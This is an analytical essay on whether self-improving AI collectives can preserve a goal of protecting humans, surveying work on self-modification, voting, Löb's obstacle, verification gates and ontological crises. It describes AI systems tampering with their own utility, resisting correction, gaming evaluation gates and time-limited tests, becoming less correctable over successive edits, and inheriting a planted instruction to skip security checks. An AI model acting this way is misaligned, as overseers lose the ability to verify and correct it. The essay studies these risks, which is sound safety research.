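Everitt and colleagues prove that these results hold generally. A hedonistic agent always does best by adopting a goal that any outcome satisfies. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 forever, after which it only has to make sure that nobody changes it back. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself and may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it gives itself will also act optimally by the original goal.

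*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) presented a proof that an agent will not modify its utility function, but only for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition. Their realistic agent will make only harmless changes, however it breaks ties.

A collective's procedures can make it hedonistic or ignorant, whatever its members are like. If it judges each redesign by asking the redesigned members how satisfied they are, it will come to favour members that are easy to satisfy. If it approves a change to one department assuming the others will carry on as before, it makes the ignorant agent's mistake.

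The theorem that the realistic agent is safe assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also leaves open whether the agent will tamper with its evidence. A collective might therefore keep its concern for human welfare but alter the instruments that measure that welfare.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem also assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed this assumption. Their imperfect agent may fall short of the best achievable value by a small amount ε, reckoned from the moment of choice. If it can't modify itself, its loss stays within ε at every later time too. If it can, then after t steps it may be losing as much as

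min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

where the second term is the most that any agent could have achieved. The reason is discounting. A loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) times its size today, so a big enough delay makes even a disaster look smaller than ε. The agent can then install a successor that will behave terribly in the distant future and still be within its permitted margin of error.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent can achieve at most 10. If ε is 0.01, a thousandth of that maximum, the possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps and reaches the full 10 by step 67. For a more patient agent, with γ at 0.99, the possible loss takes more than 900 steps to become total. Humans alive at the later date would bear the whole loss, even though the agent that caused it gave it little weight.

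Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the world, or too much impatience. These flaws are less dangerous than errors in choosing, because the losses they cause don't grow with time. If the utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 out of 10 with the numbers above, however many times the agent is redesigned. Such an agent rejects changes that its utility function rates as worse, and that function is nearly right. A small error in the wording of a protective goal may therefore do less harm over the centuries than small errors in choosing successors.

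These are worst cases, because the model allows any modification at any time and includes nobody who could correct the agent from outside. Real errors might also partly cancel out. Tětek and colleagues suspect that more realistic models would show similar exponential decline in the long run, but they have not proved it. They also leave open whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more reluctant to modify itself.

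### When other agents can see the goal

Both papers assume that the world doesn't react to an agent's choice of goal, but other agents do react. Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may deliberately change a final goal, and two of them are social. In the first, others can perceive the agent's goals, so it may change them to make a better impression. For example, if potential partners might refuse a deal because they don't trust it to keep its side, it could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let them verify this. In the second, others have preferences about the agent's goals, and it may change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.

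The other two exceptions can arise even for a solitary agent. It may want to have certain goals, as someone might want to become compassionate. Or part of its goal may matter too rarely to justify the storage and processing it requires. For example, a collective might delete an elaborate rule about protecting humans in a kind of disaster it never expects to happen.

Omohundro had also noticed some of these exceptions. He credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might deter attackers by adding a desire for costly revenge to its utility function and then revealing it.

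*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the social exceptions further. In its example, an AI system would benefit if a woman called Alice treated it nicely. It promises to reward her, but Alice foresees that it will have nothing to gain from keeping the promise once she has been nice, so she is mean and both miss out. If the system visibly changed its utility function so that breaking its word was painful, she would believe the promise, and the system would do better even by its original goal. Such a change requires that the agent expects to gain by its original goal, that it cares how others will treat it, and that they can at least partly see its goal.

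A good reputation is a weaker substitute because, as Miller and colleagues point out, an agent that can rewrite itself has less to lose from cheating. It can win back trust afterward by changing its utility function.

Such exceptions could give an agent a protective goal. In a story that opens the paper, a system that wants only paperclips realises that its programmers may turn it off. To avoid this, it gives their desires half the weight in its utility function, and later gives a third to the flourishing of humanity. By the time it could overpower everyone, it no longer wants to. It now values its new goal for its own sake, and searches its own code for hidden mechanisms that might restore the old one.

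Other agents could also lead a member to drop its goal of protecting humans. A coalition might require agents to agree to stop putting humans first before they could join. Anyone able to threaten humans could blackmail a member known to care about them, which could give that member reason to make itself care less.

Miller and colleagues think that an agent far more powerful than everyone else would not need to change its goals, while one that faced a few strong rivals would make some changes. A collective can be in both positions, because it may have nothing to fear from outsiders while its members still have to deal with one another.

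### Majority votes on successors

It isn't obvious whose present goal a group will use to judge a change to itself. Identical copies share one goal, so the argument for guarding it applies to them directly. It also applies to members that have merged their aims into a single weighted sum, like the one in Harsanyi's theorem. But if members with different aims vote on each redesign, the winning majority judges it by its own present goal, and that majority can be different every time.

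Suppose a collective has three members, a, b and c, that share 100 units of computing power a year with a community of humans. Each year the members vote on a design for the collective's next version, which sets how it will divide the units. At first, each member gets 30 units and the humans get 10. Each member values a division at its own share plus 1.5 times the humans' share, so it would rather give a unit to the humans than keep it. But nobody proposes giving the humans more, because the founders believed that 10 units cover everything the humans need.

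| Design | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c | Humans | Value to a, b, c | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 45, 45, 45 | |
| Amendment 1 | 38 | 38 | 17 | 7 | 48.5, 48.5, 27.5 | a, b |
| Amendment 2 | 6 | 44 | 46 | 4 | 12, 50, 52 | b, c |
| Amendment 3 | 47 | 0 | 53 | 0 | 47, 0, 53 | a, c |
| Amendment 4 | 48 | 26 | 26 | 0 | 48, 26, 26 | a, b |
| Amendment 5 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 30, 35, 35 | b, c |

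Each amendment wins by two votes to one. After five votes the humans have nothing, and every member is below the 45 it started with. This happens even though no member has changed its goal, stopped caring about humans, or miscounted.

In a collective of three members that decides by majority, two members can always gain at the expense of the third. However the collective divides the units, at least one member has some, and the other two can take them without touching the humans' share. So whatever the design, some majority would gain by changing it. A proposer can then also reduce the humans' share in each deal, as long as both winners still come out ahead.

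The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a general result of this kind in 1976. Suppose policies differ in at least two respects, and each voter prefers policies closer to a personal favourite. Unless the favourites are balanced so that some policy can't be beaten by any other, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. His theorem doesn't strictly cover the illustration here, because the members rank designs by a sum and not by closeness, but here too every design loses a majority vote to some other design. Whoever chooses the order of the proposals can have great power over the outcome.

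A sixth vote could restore the original design, and it would be unanimous, so the collective would have gone in a circle. Omohundro describes an individual with the same fault, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving between them. He expected a self-improving system to remove such faults. A collective might also remove them, but a year without any resources could kill the humans before the sixth vote, and a member that controlled the agenda might never call that vote.

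### Foresight, unanimity and entrenched clauses

The members in the illustration vote like the ignorant agent described by Everitt and colleagues. They judge each design by their present goals but ignore how the next majority will respond to it. They could do better by anticipating that response.

Suppose the members know all five proposals and their order, and each votes with the final result in mind. If they reject the first amendment, a and c will pass the third, which gives them 47 and 53 instead of 45 and leaves b with nothing. Members a and c would then keep it, because moving to the fourth would lead to the fifth, where both do worse. Members a and b therefore pass the first amendment and defend it against all the others. Member b rejects even the second, because its gain there would last only until a and c passed the third.

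The humans end up with 7 units instead of none, but they still lose 3 even with perfect foresight. Foresight works here only because the members know which vote is the last. A collective that redesigns itself indefinitely has no last vote to reason back from. Its members would have to predict what successors cleverer than themselves would propose, and Tětek and colleagues found that small errors in judging successors could grow.

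Requiring unanimity works better in this example. If the humans' share is h, the values of the three members add up to 100 + 3.5h. At the start that is 135, or 45 each. Any cut in h lowers the total, so at least one member's value must fall below 45, and that member will veto the cut. This protection depends on how much the members care about the humans' share. If each gave it a weight below one-third, they could all gain by dividing it among themselves, and they would vote unanimously to do so.

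Unanimity also makes useful changes harder. In a collective of thousands, one faulty or hostile member could block every improvement or demand concessions in return for its consent. A member might veto a safer successor just because the successor would make it obsolete. Members may also trade away their vetoes by contract, as the Carer did with the Builder.

Giving the humans a vote is a milder remedy. If a tie counted as a rejection, none of the five amendments could replace the original design, because the humans would always vote with c or another losing member. This works with three members, but with 10,000 the humans would need a veto. The humans would also need to understand what they were voting on.

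The collective could instead adopt a clause that it may never amend, such as a rule that the humans always receive at least 10 units. This rule would block all five amendments and leave the members free to compete for the other 90 units. National constitutions contain similar clauses. Germany's forbids any amendment affecting the principle that human dignity is inviolable.

The clause also has to apply to itself. If a majority can repeal it, a and b will do so and then pass the first amendment. It must cover the voting rule, the admission of new members and everything the collective builds too. Omohundro doubted that such barriers could hold back a powerful system whose goals gave it a reason to get past them. He thought that if designers made such a system averse to changing its own code, it might build other agents to do the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software and rewrite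 that. Similarly, a collective could leave its charter untouched and move all its work to a second collective without one.

A clause will last longer if the members want it to. In the illustration they have good reason to, since 45 is better than the 30 or 35 they would otherwise get. They could also use the exception for credible commitments. Bostrom notes that agents able to change their own goals openly could use this ability to enforce deals among themselves. Each member would adopt the clause as a final goal and let the others inspect the result. Realistic agents would then have the usual reason to keep that goal. This seems the most promising remedy, provided the inspection is reliable.

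Its main drawback is that it can entrench a mistake. Everitt and colleagues warn that if designers try to correct a badly specified utility function, a realistic agent will resist. If the agent is supposed to learn its values gradually, and its utility function changes as it learns, it will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. Human constitutions have entrenched wrongs too. The framers of the United States Constitution protected the slave trade with an unamendable clause, under which no amendment before 1808 could give Congress the power to ban the import of slaves.

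How much to entrench a goal therefore depends on how good it is initially. If the goal is nearly right, entrenching it keeps the loss small and constant, when it might otherwise grow until it is total, as in the results of Tětek and colleagues. If the goal is badly wrong, the constant loss is itself catastrophic, and it would be better to keep the goal open to correction.

The wording of the clause matters too. Suppose the founders were mistaken and the humans need 20 units. A clause that gave them exactly 10 would block an increase that all three members would vote for, while a clause that gave them at least 10 would allow it. But if the humans actually lack clean water, a guaranteed supply of computing power will do little for them, and the clause would stop a majority from converting some of it into water.

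## Checking that a changed system still has the goal

An entrenched clause protects humans only if the collective can tell whether a proposed successor will follow it. Even if every member would reject a successor that lacked the protective goal, they will still approve a redesign that accidentally removes the goal without anyone noticing.

Checking a successor's goal is difficult because a collective builds successors to be cleverer than itself. If it could predict everything a successor would do, it would hardly need the successor. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares asked how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. Such an agent can't check each of its successor's decisions, so it has to judge how the successor makes them.

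### Löb's theorem

A mathematical proof would be the best kind of check, because it covers situations that nobody has thought to test. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe for humans. It writes its proofs in a formal system T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. Its case for the successor goes like this:

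1. The successor will act only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish how the successor works by reading its program, but it can't prove in T that T's proofs of safety are reliable, even though it already relies on them for its own decisions. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which applies to any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. So T can prove that its proofs of a claim are reliable only when it can prove the claim itself. If it could do this for every claim, it would prove every claim, including the false ones.

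The proof depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Take any claim S, such as "this factory is safe for humans", and construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". Suppose T proves that its proofs of S are reliable. If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is mechanical. From those two results T can prove S, and S is then true because T's proofs of S are reliable. So if T proves L, then S, which is equivalent to L. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves L, and therefore S. The argument uses no facts about the factory, so under the same assumption T would also prove that a factory that poisoned everyone was safe.

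Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described what this means for self-modifying agents in a 2013 draft, and the problem became known as the Löbian obstacle. It arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the agent. The successor may be safe, but the agent can't prove it this way. A member of a collective would have the same trouble justifying its trust in the other members or in its own future self.

### Ways round the obstacle

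One remedy is for the agent to reason in a stronger system than its successor does. If it uses T plus an axiom that T's proofs are reliable, it can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only successors that use a system weaker than T. A collective that started with a hundred spare axioms of this kind would run out after a hundred generations.

The agent could instead approve any successor whose program forbids it to act without a proof in T. This avoids the question of whether T is reliable, but it prevents all later generations from adopting a better logic. It also rules out successors that don't reason by formal proof, which includes every large AI system in use.

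Older members could also check each proof before the successor acts on it. They would then not need to trust its proofs in general, and checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it. This works only as long as the successor waits for them. If it makes a billion decisions a month, the checking could use up most of what the collective gained by building it.

Most recent work replaces proof with probability. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) describes the general aim as finding properties that "tile". A property tiles if an agent that has it, and whose successor has it, will never choose a modification that removes it. In a reply to a reader, he writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because results about expected value can be strong enough without a proof that every action is safe.

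These results have limits. A reflective oracle lets an agent hold consistent beliefs about agents like itself, but only by letting it look ahead to the output of any computation. Demski points out that it is easy to trust someone whose every action you can foresee. Logical induction, which describes agents that must guess the answers to calculations they can't finish, has produced a limited tiling result. Demski expects that even a complete theory of this kind would mainly cover AI systems whose values are already fully specified, which leaves out much of the difficulty in protecting humans.

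Researchers have made some progress since 2025. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* starts from a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport about agents that choose a policy in advance for every situation they might meet. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its beliefs are coherent and it knows all their logical consequences, which no real agent does. The paper shows that if the agent slightly misjudges its own future choices, the error can add to its preference for modifying itself but is not amplified. If the agent keeps learning, its average error tends to zero over time.

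An agent whose average error tends to zero could still make a mistake that is fatal to humans. For example, an agent that makes a serious mistake at step 10, another at step 100, another at step 1,000 and so on has an average error that tends to zero, but it never stops making mistakes. The strongest version of the result also requires the agent to keep exploring its environment, which could mean experimenting on people.

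None of this yet covers a collective with many different goals. Critch's work on agents that serve several parties shows only that the agreement between the parties is efficient. Demski would like to extend it so that each party could trust the agent and be sure that the outcome is not catastrophic by that party's values. That would be close to what humans need from a collective, but in 2024 he knew of nobody else still working on tiling.

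### What an automatic gate can guarantee

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews the field and finds that developers of self-improving systems have mostly given up on proof in favour of statistical tests and external benchmarks. Such a test is sound if it never approves a successor that is not an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test can be both.

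Their proof constructs a successor for which either decision by the gate is wrong. The successor first runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result from the theory of computation, guarantees that such a program exists, because it allows a program to use a complete description of itself. The same construction works if the gate checks whether a successor still protects humans. The successor would then neglect humans if the gate approved it and protect them if the gate rejected it.

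The theorem has four assumptions:

- The gate is a program that always finishes with a yes or a no.
- A successor can be any program at all, including one that runs the gate or never stops running.
- A successor's score depends only on what it does, not on how its code is written, and at least one achievable score is higher than another.
- The gate must be right about every possible pair of current version and successor.

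The assumption about behaviour matters for a protective clause because a gate can easily check that the clause's text is still in a successor's code, but can't always determine whether the successor will act on it. The requirement to be right about every possible successor is very demanding, since a collective may never meet anything like the successor that the gate would misjudge. So the theorem allows useful gates, but not one that works without exception.

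Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the basic result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. They also rule out some apparent ways around it. The gate still fails if, instead of judging every proposal, it only has to pick one good successor from a list whenever the list contains one, even if it can read the code of the program that writes the list. That program can include one candidate that is good only if the gate doesn't pick it, and fill the rest of the list with copies of the current version.

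A gate that uses coin flips and errs at most a third of the time is no better than one that doesn't, because an ordinary program could try every sequence of flips and give the more likely answer. Hiding the gate makes the fatal successor harder to build, but that successor still exists. Designers can also learn about the gate by seeing which proposals it accepts.

Adding automatic reviewers doesn't help either. One program could simulate a group of proposers, reviewers and coordinators, so a majority vote among 10,000 automatic reviewers is still a single gate. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, but that isn't evidence that humans would judge a superintelligent successor well.

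The collective can do better if it gives up completeness and approves a successor only when the proposal includes a proof that it is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, works this way. If the proof system is reliable, this check never approves a bad successor, but it will miss infinitely many good ones. For a protective goal, losing some progress by rejecting a safe successor is usually better than approving an unsafe one, which could be catastrophic for humans. However, Löb's obstacle returns when the proposed change is to the proof system itself.

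### How humans can lose while the test scores rise

Another way around this problem is to limit the test. If the gate runs each successor for a fixed time on a fixed number of proposals, it can pick out an improvement, as measured within those limits, whenever there is one. The fatal successor no longer works, because it can't finish running the gate inside itself in the time allowed. But the gate doesn't test what happens after the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show that this can be enough to ruin the goal.

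Their example is about abstract tasks, but it applies equally to a collective that looks after ten towns. At first, the collective takes a day to get help to each town, but it helps all ten. Its gate tests each successor by counting the towns that get help within an hour. Each redesign gets help to one more town within an hour but abandons another town.

| Redesigns so far | Fast help | Slow help | No help | Test score | Towns helped |
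|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate approves all five redesigns, each time correctly by its own measure, yet by the end half the towns get no help. This can happen without the successors deceiving anyone or any program referring to itself. A reviewer who occasionally ran a day-long test would find the loss at once, so Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget. They do not say how quickly the loss could grow if designers learned when the longer tests would happen.

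A collective is more likely to fail this way than through the fatal successor. Any practical measure of human welfare covers a limited time and leaves something out. A collective that redesigns itself thousands of times will find many ways to raise its score at the expense of what the measure omits.

### Rewriting the checks

So far the gate has stayed the same while the successors changed. But a collective that improves its own methods will also want to improve its gate. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that changing how a system improves itself can invalidate earlier verification. If a gate works well for forty generations and the forty-first replaces it, the old gate's record is no evidence about the new one. Scores may also rise after the change only because the new gate measures something else.

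Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that a system able to rewrite all of this machinery has no unconditional standard left for whether it is still the same system. In his model, an operator D labels the system's parts and an operator U updates the system. If the order of the two operations makes no difference (UD = DU), the update has not changed the labels. Otherwise, any self-description built from those labels will generally change too, unless the changes cancel out.

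Suppose one of the labels marks which part of a collective's code is the protective rule. If an update changes the labels, the collective might truthfully report that the rule is intact, because the label now refers to something else. To notice the change, it would need some standard that the update had not changed.

Perrier's argument is about identity and not directly about goals. A collective could lose every fixed test of whether it was the same system and still happen to treat humans well. The argument also doesn't apply if the collective exempts something from modification. As he notes, ordinary software gets its fixed standard from outside, through version records and cryptographic signatures. Even John von Neumann's theoretical self-reproducing machine copied a description of itself without altering it. A collective should therefore keep its standard for checking successors where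 its redesigns can't change it.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that edits which make a system better at its work can also make it harder to correct later. They imagine a learner that responds both to rewards for its tasks and to human corrections. Over many edits, it gives the corrections less weight because they slow its work down. Its performance stays high and its update procedure still runs, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less, without it ever having decided to resist anyone.

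To illustrate this, Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on artificial data, in what they call a toy experiment. They stopped one version at a fixed limit and let another go on to more than twice that limit. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. The same corrective training then raised accuracy on new examples by 0.0050 in the first version and by 0.0044 in the second, which is 12 per cent less. This is weak evidence, because the difference of 0.0006 is much smaller than the spread of 0.003 to 0.004 around each figure.

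The mechanism is still plausible, and the proposed safeguard takes little effort to try. A collective could give each successor a standard set of corrections, measure how much its behaviour changes, and reject any successor that changes too little. Wang and colleagues add that this check must be outside the part of the system that can edit itself, because otherwise the system can loosen the check whenever it becomes inconvenient.

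A collective that remains easy to correct is also easier to corrupt, because anyone who can send it corrections can try to persuade it that humans need less protection. The collective would therefore need to control who may correct it.

### Approximate invariants and gradual change

If no proof or gate is perfect, a collective might do better to accept some risk and try to reduce it. Bukatin (2024) takes this view in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*. He thinks researchers gave the Löbian obstacle too much attention, and regards it as only one of many reasons why proofs never give complete assurance. The formal description may not match the world, the proof-checking software may have a bug, or its operators may make a mistake. His example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which ended in disaster after errors in the verification process made its guarantees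 worthless.

Bukatin proposes looking for invariants that hold approximately, and combining proofs with testing and with checks on the system while it runs. He thinks this is easier if changes are gradual. A collective could run a new component slowly at first and speed it up as confidence grew. It could also put a new design into a few members before the rest, and keep some members of older generations running unchanged indefinitely.

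Suppose a new design has a fault that makes a member harm someone about once every 1,000 days of operation. If a collective of 10,000 members adopted the design at once, there would be about ten such incidents on the first day. If 10 members tried it for a month, the chance of seeing the fault would be about 26 per cent. If 100 members tried it for a month, the chance would be about 95 per cent, and most of the collective would still be running the old design when the fault appeared.

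A gradual rollout would miss a fault that appears only when most members have the new design. A successor that understood the procedure could also behave well until it was in the majority. Bukatin recognises that tests in general have a related problem, because a superintelligent system with bad properties may already be too dangerous once it is running.

Gradual change also doesn't prevent slow drift, since many small changes can add up to a large one. This is the best reason to keep old versions running. The collective can then compare new versions with more than their immediate predecessors, and the old versions haven't been through the redesigns that caused the drift. But they can only judge what they understand. A version from fifty generations ago might see that a successor had abandoned a town, but not that its plan for the economy would ruin the town in ten years.

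Bukatin adds that for the goal to last, the risk of losing it at each redesign has to fall quickly enough as the system improves, because a constant risk would eventually destroy it. If the risk is 1 per cent at the first redesign and halves each time, the total risk stays below 2 per cent forever. If it falls more slowly, from 1 per cent to a half, a third and then a quarter of 1 per cent, and so on, the risks add up without limit and the goal is certain to fail eventually. Even then, it would take about 10³⁰ redesigns before failure became more likely than not. Steady improvement in checking would therefore be enough for any practical purpose, but checking would have to improve faster than successors became harder to check.

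For the same reason, each version must both preserve the goal and care whether its successors will check their own successors. If a collective passes on the protective goal intact but also passes on a slightly careless attitude to redesign, the goal could be lost several generations later.

### Many copies and shared faults

A collective has an advantage over a single mind because its members can check one another. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in a 2022 report on artificial general intelligence and lock-in that digital systems could preserve detailed goals for millions of years or longer. Computers can copy information exactly, store it in many places and correct errors by comparing the copies.

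Suppose a collective keeps five copies of its protective goal, and each has a 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year, independently of the others. At the end of each year the collective compares them and restores any odd ones to the version that most of them share. This fails only if at least three are corrupted in the same year. The probability is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

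This is about a thousand times lower than the risk for one copy. Over 1,000 years the goal has a 99 per cent chance of surviving, while a single copy would almost certainly be lost. The repairs matter as much as the number of copies. If the collective waited 50 years before comparing the copies, each would have a 39 per cent chance of being corrupted, and the chance that most were corrupted would be about 31 per cent.

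The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a fault that corrupts all five at once, the total risk rises to about 0.101 per cent a year. Five copies are then only about ten times safer than one, and the chance of losing the goal within 1,000 years rises from 1 per cent to 64 per cent. Adding more copies would hardly help, because the shared fault would keep the risk at 0.1 per cent a year or higher.

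Copies of an AI system run the same code, so an argument that persuades one of them to neglect humans could persuade them all. A fault in the program that compares the copies could also affect them all. Redesign is another shared risk, because it normally changes every copy in the same way on purpose. Comparing the copies afterward can confirm that they all received the new version correctly, but not that the new version still has the old goal.

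Successors can also inherit a fault from a common ancestor. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that could modify both its working agent and its own improvement procedure. The experimenters planted tasks that rewarded the system for skipping a security check on websites. The system wrote a permanent instruction to skip the check, and its successors inherited it. They kept writing insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. A vote among those successors would not have found the fault, since they all had it.

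The obvious remedy is to use members of different designs. If different developers build them with different code and training data, a single bug or misleading input is less likely to affect them all. If this cut the chance of a shared fault in the example above from 0.001 to 0.00001, the total risk would be about 0.00002, and the collective would regain most of the benefit of having five copies.

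But members with different designs are harder to compare. Identical copies can compare their stored goals bit by bit, and any difference is a sign of corruption. Members with different designs store their goals in different forms, so they can compare only their verdicts on particular cases, and they will sometimes disagree even when nothing is wrong. One may think human welfare is mainly a matter of health, while another gives more weight to freedom. If uncorrupted members disagree on 2 per cent of cases, a member whose goal has shifted enough to change its verdict on 1 per cent of cases will look normal.

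The collective could reduce these disagreements by giving every member the same detailed definition of human welfare, but every member would then share any error in that definition. It could also keep several designs and run several copies of each. Copies of the same design would compare their goals exactly, which would catch random corruption. Different designs would compare their verdicts on a large set of cases, which would catch faults that affected a whole design and were large enough to stand out. This comparison would miss an error that all the designs had learned from the same mistaken examples of human welfare.

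## Whom the goal should cover

A collective could preserve the exact wording of its protective goal for thousands of years and still lose the goal, because the words might stop referring to the same beings. The meaning of "human" could change in this way, and the more general terms that might replace it have their own problems.

### Ontological crises

An agent plans with a model of the world, and the things and states that the model distinguishes are the agent's ontology. Programmers define the agent's goal in those terms. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, the old goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. The agent must then reinterpret the goal before it can pursue it. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

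His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so it no longer knows which states of the world meet its goal.

Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejected this because people care about the world itself, and inputs are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. For example, a collective whose goal was to receive reports that humans were well could write false reports itself.

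He proposed translating the goal instead. Each state in the new model gets a set of probabilities φ, which measure how well it matches each state in the old one. The value of a new state s is then

U_new(s) = φ₁(s) × U_old(1) + φ₂(s) × U_old(2) + …

with one term for every old state. A computer searches for the probabilities, and for a second set that translates in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a state, predicts the effect of an action in the other model and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as if it had never left the first model.

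De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns there are five cells. The best of ten searches matched the new right end to the old one with near certainty, so the agent still goes to the right end.

The match is less clear in the middle of the corridor, where the search matched the new third cell to the old second and third cells with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. Suppose the agent's goal had been to stand in the old third cell. In the translated goal, the new third cell is worth 0.496 and the new fourth cell is worth 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. But whoever set the goal might have meant either "third from the left" or "next to last", and didn't have to choose because these were the same cell in the old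 model.

De Blanc described his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and the search becomes impractical for large ones.

### What "human" would mean after uploading

"Human" is like the third cell, because it applies to beings with several features at once. They have human parents, a human genome, a living body, and human memories and feelings. Future technology could separate these features. An upload, a working copy of someone's brain in software, would have the memories but not the body. A hybrid might have electronics in place of half its brain. Descendants with heavily edited genomes would have human ancestors but might differ from them more than chimpanzees do from us.

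If the collective excludes uploads, people who upload themselves lose its protection, even if they remember being promised it. If it gives uploads partial credit, as in the corridor, the result could be worse for everyone else. Suppose it counts an upload as half a human, and an upload needs a hundredth of the resources that a person with a body needs. The resources that support one such person could support 100 uploads, which count as 50 humans. A collective that wanted to maximize human welfare would then have a strong reason to replace people with uploads.

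Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when a concept is sure to survive translation. They imagine two agents that make the same predictions about some set of observations but explain them with different concepts. The first agent can be sure that its concept can be worked out from the second agent's concepts if, and only if, the concept meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the concept's value, one part of the observations tells you nothing more about the others.
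- Redundancy: any one part is enough to work out the concept's value.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. Every region of the gas has the same temperature, and once you know it, the details of one region give you no information about a distant one. The concept in de Blanc's example might therefore carry over to quantum physics. The result also holds approximately for concepts that nearly meet the conditions, but some sets of observations have no such concept.

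The concept "human" used to nearly meet the redundancy condition, because a blood sample, a brain scan or an hour's conversation could each show that someone was human. Language models have already made conversation a less reliable test, and an uploaded mind would have no blood to sample. The tests would then give different results, so the theorem would no longer guarantee a translation.

Even if a guaranteed translation let a collective recover the old meaning of "human" from its new model, the collective might not use that meaning in its goal. The Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* adds that such changes might go undetected until they cause harm.

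### Bukatin's case against human-centred goals

Bukatin thinks that goals centred on humans are the wrong kind to give a self-improving collective. His argument has roughly four premises:

1. The collective will reorganise itself drastically many times.
2. A goal will last through this only if the collective has its own reason to keep it at every stage.
3. A human-centred goal imposed by outsiders gives it no such reason.
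4. Some more general goals do.

He concludes in Bukatin's 2024 notes that researchers should look for general invariants from which the safety of humans would follow.

The third premise is the weakest. Omohundro's argument implies that a collective whose final goal is to protect humans has a reason to keep that goal, wherever it came from. The premise is more plausible for rules that members obey without sharing their purpose. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori argue in *Safety without alignment* (2023) that as an agent develops, it gets better at escaping constraints imposed by others. The premise is also somewhat plausible when members vote on each redesign, because shifting majorities can remove a goal that most members still hold.

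The argument also combines two separate objections, one about where a goal comes from and one about whom it covers. Designers could impose a general goal, such as concern for all sentient beings, and a collective that includes many powerful uploaded people might adopt a human-centred goal without outside pressure. So even if imposed goals are fragile, human-centred goals aren't necessarily fragile.

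A better argument for general goals is that they don't depend on what one species happens to be like now. But general terms can be less clear than specific ones. A future scientist could easily check whether something "carries this sequence of DNA", but nobody can yet say with confidence whether anything much unlike a human "has subjective experience". Another argument for a general rule is that the collective's members might want one because it would cover them too.

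Bukatin's clearest example of a goal that would last is the collective's own survival. In *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety*, he suggests that superintelligent systems will make discoveries in physics as important as relativity and quantum mechanics. Careless experiments or new weapons based on these discoveries could destroy the AI systems along with everything else. So the collective would have a reason to control dangerous experiments at every stage of its development, which would also benefit humans.

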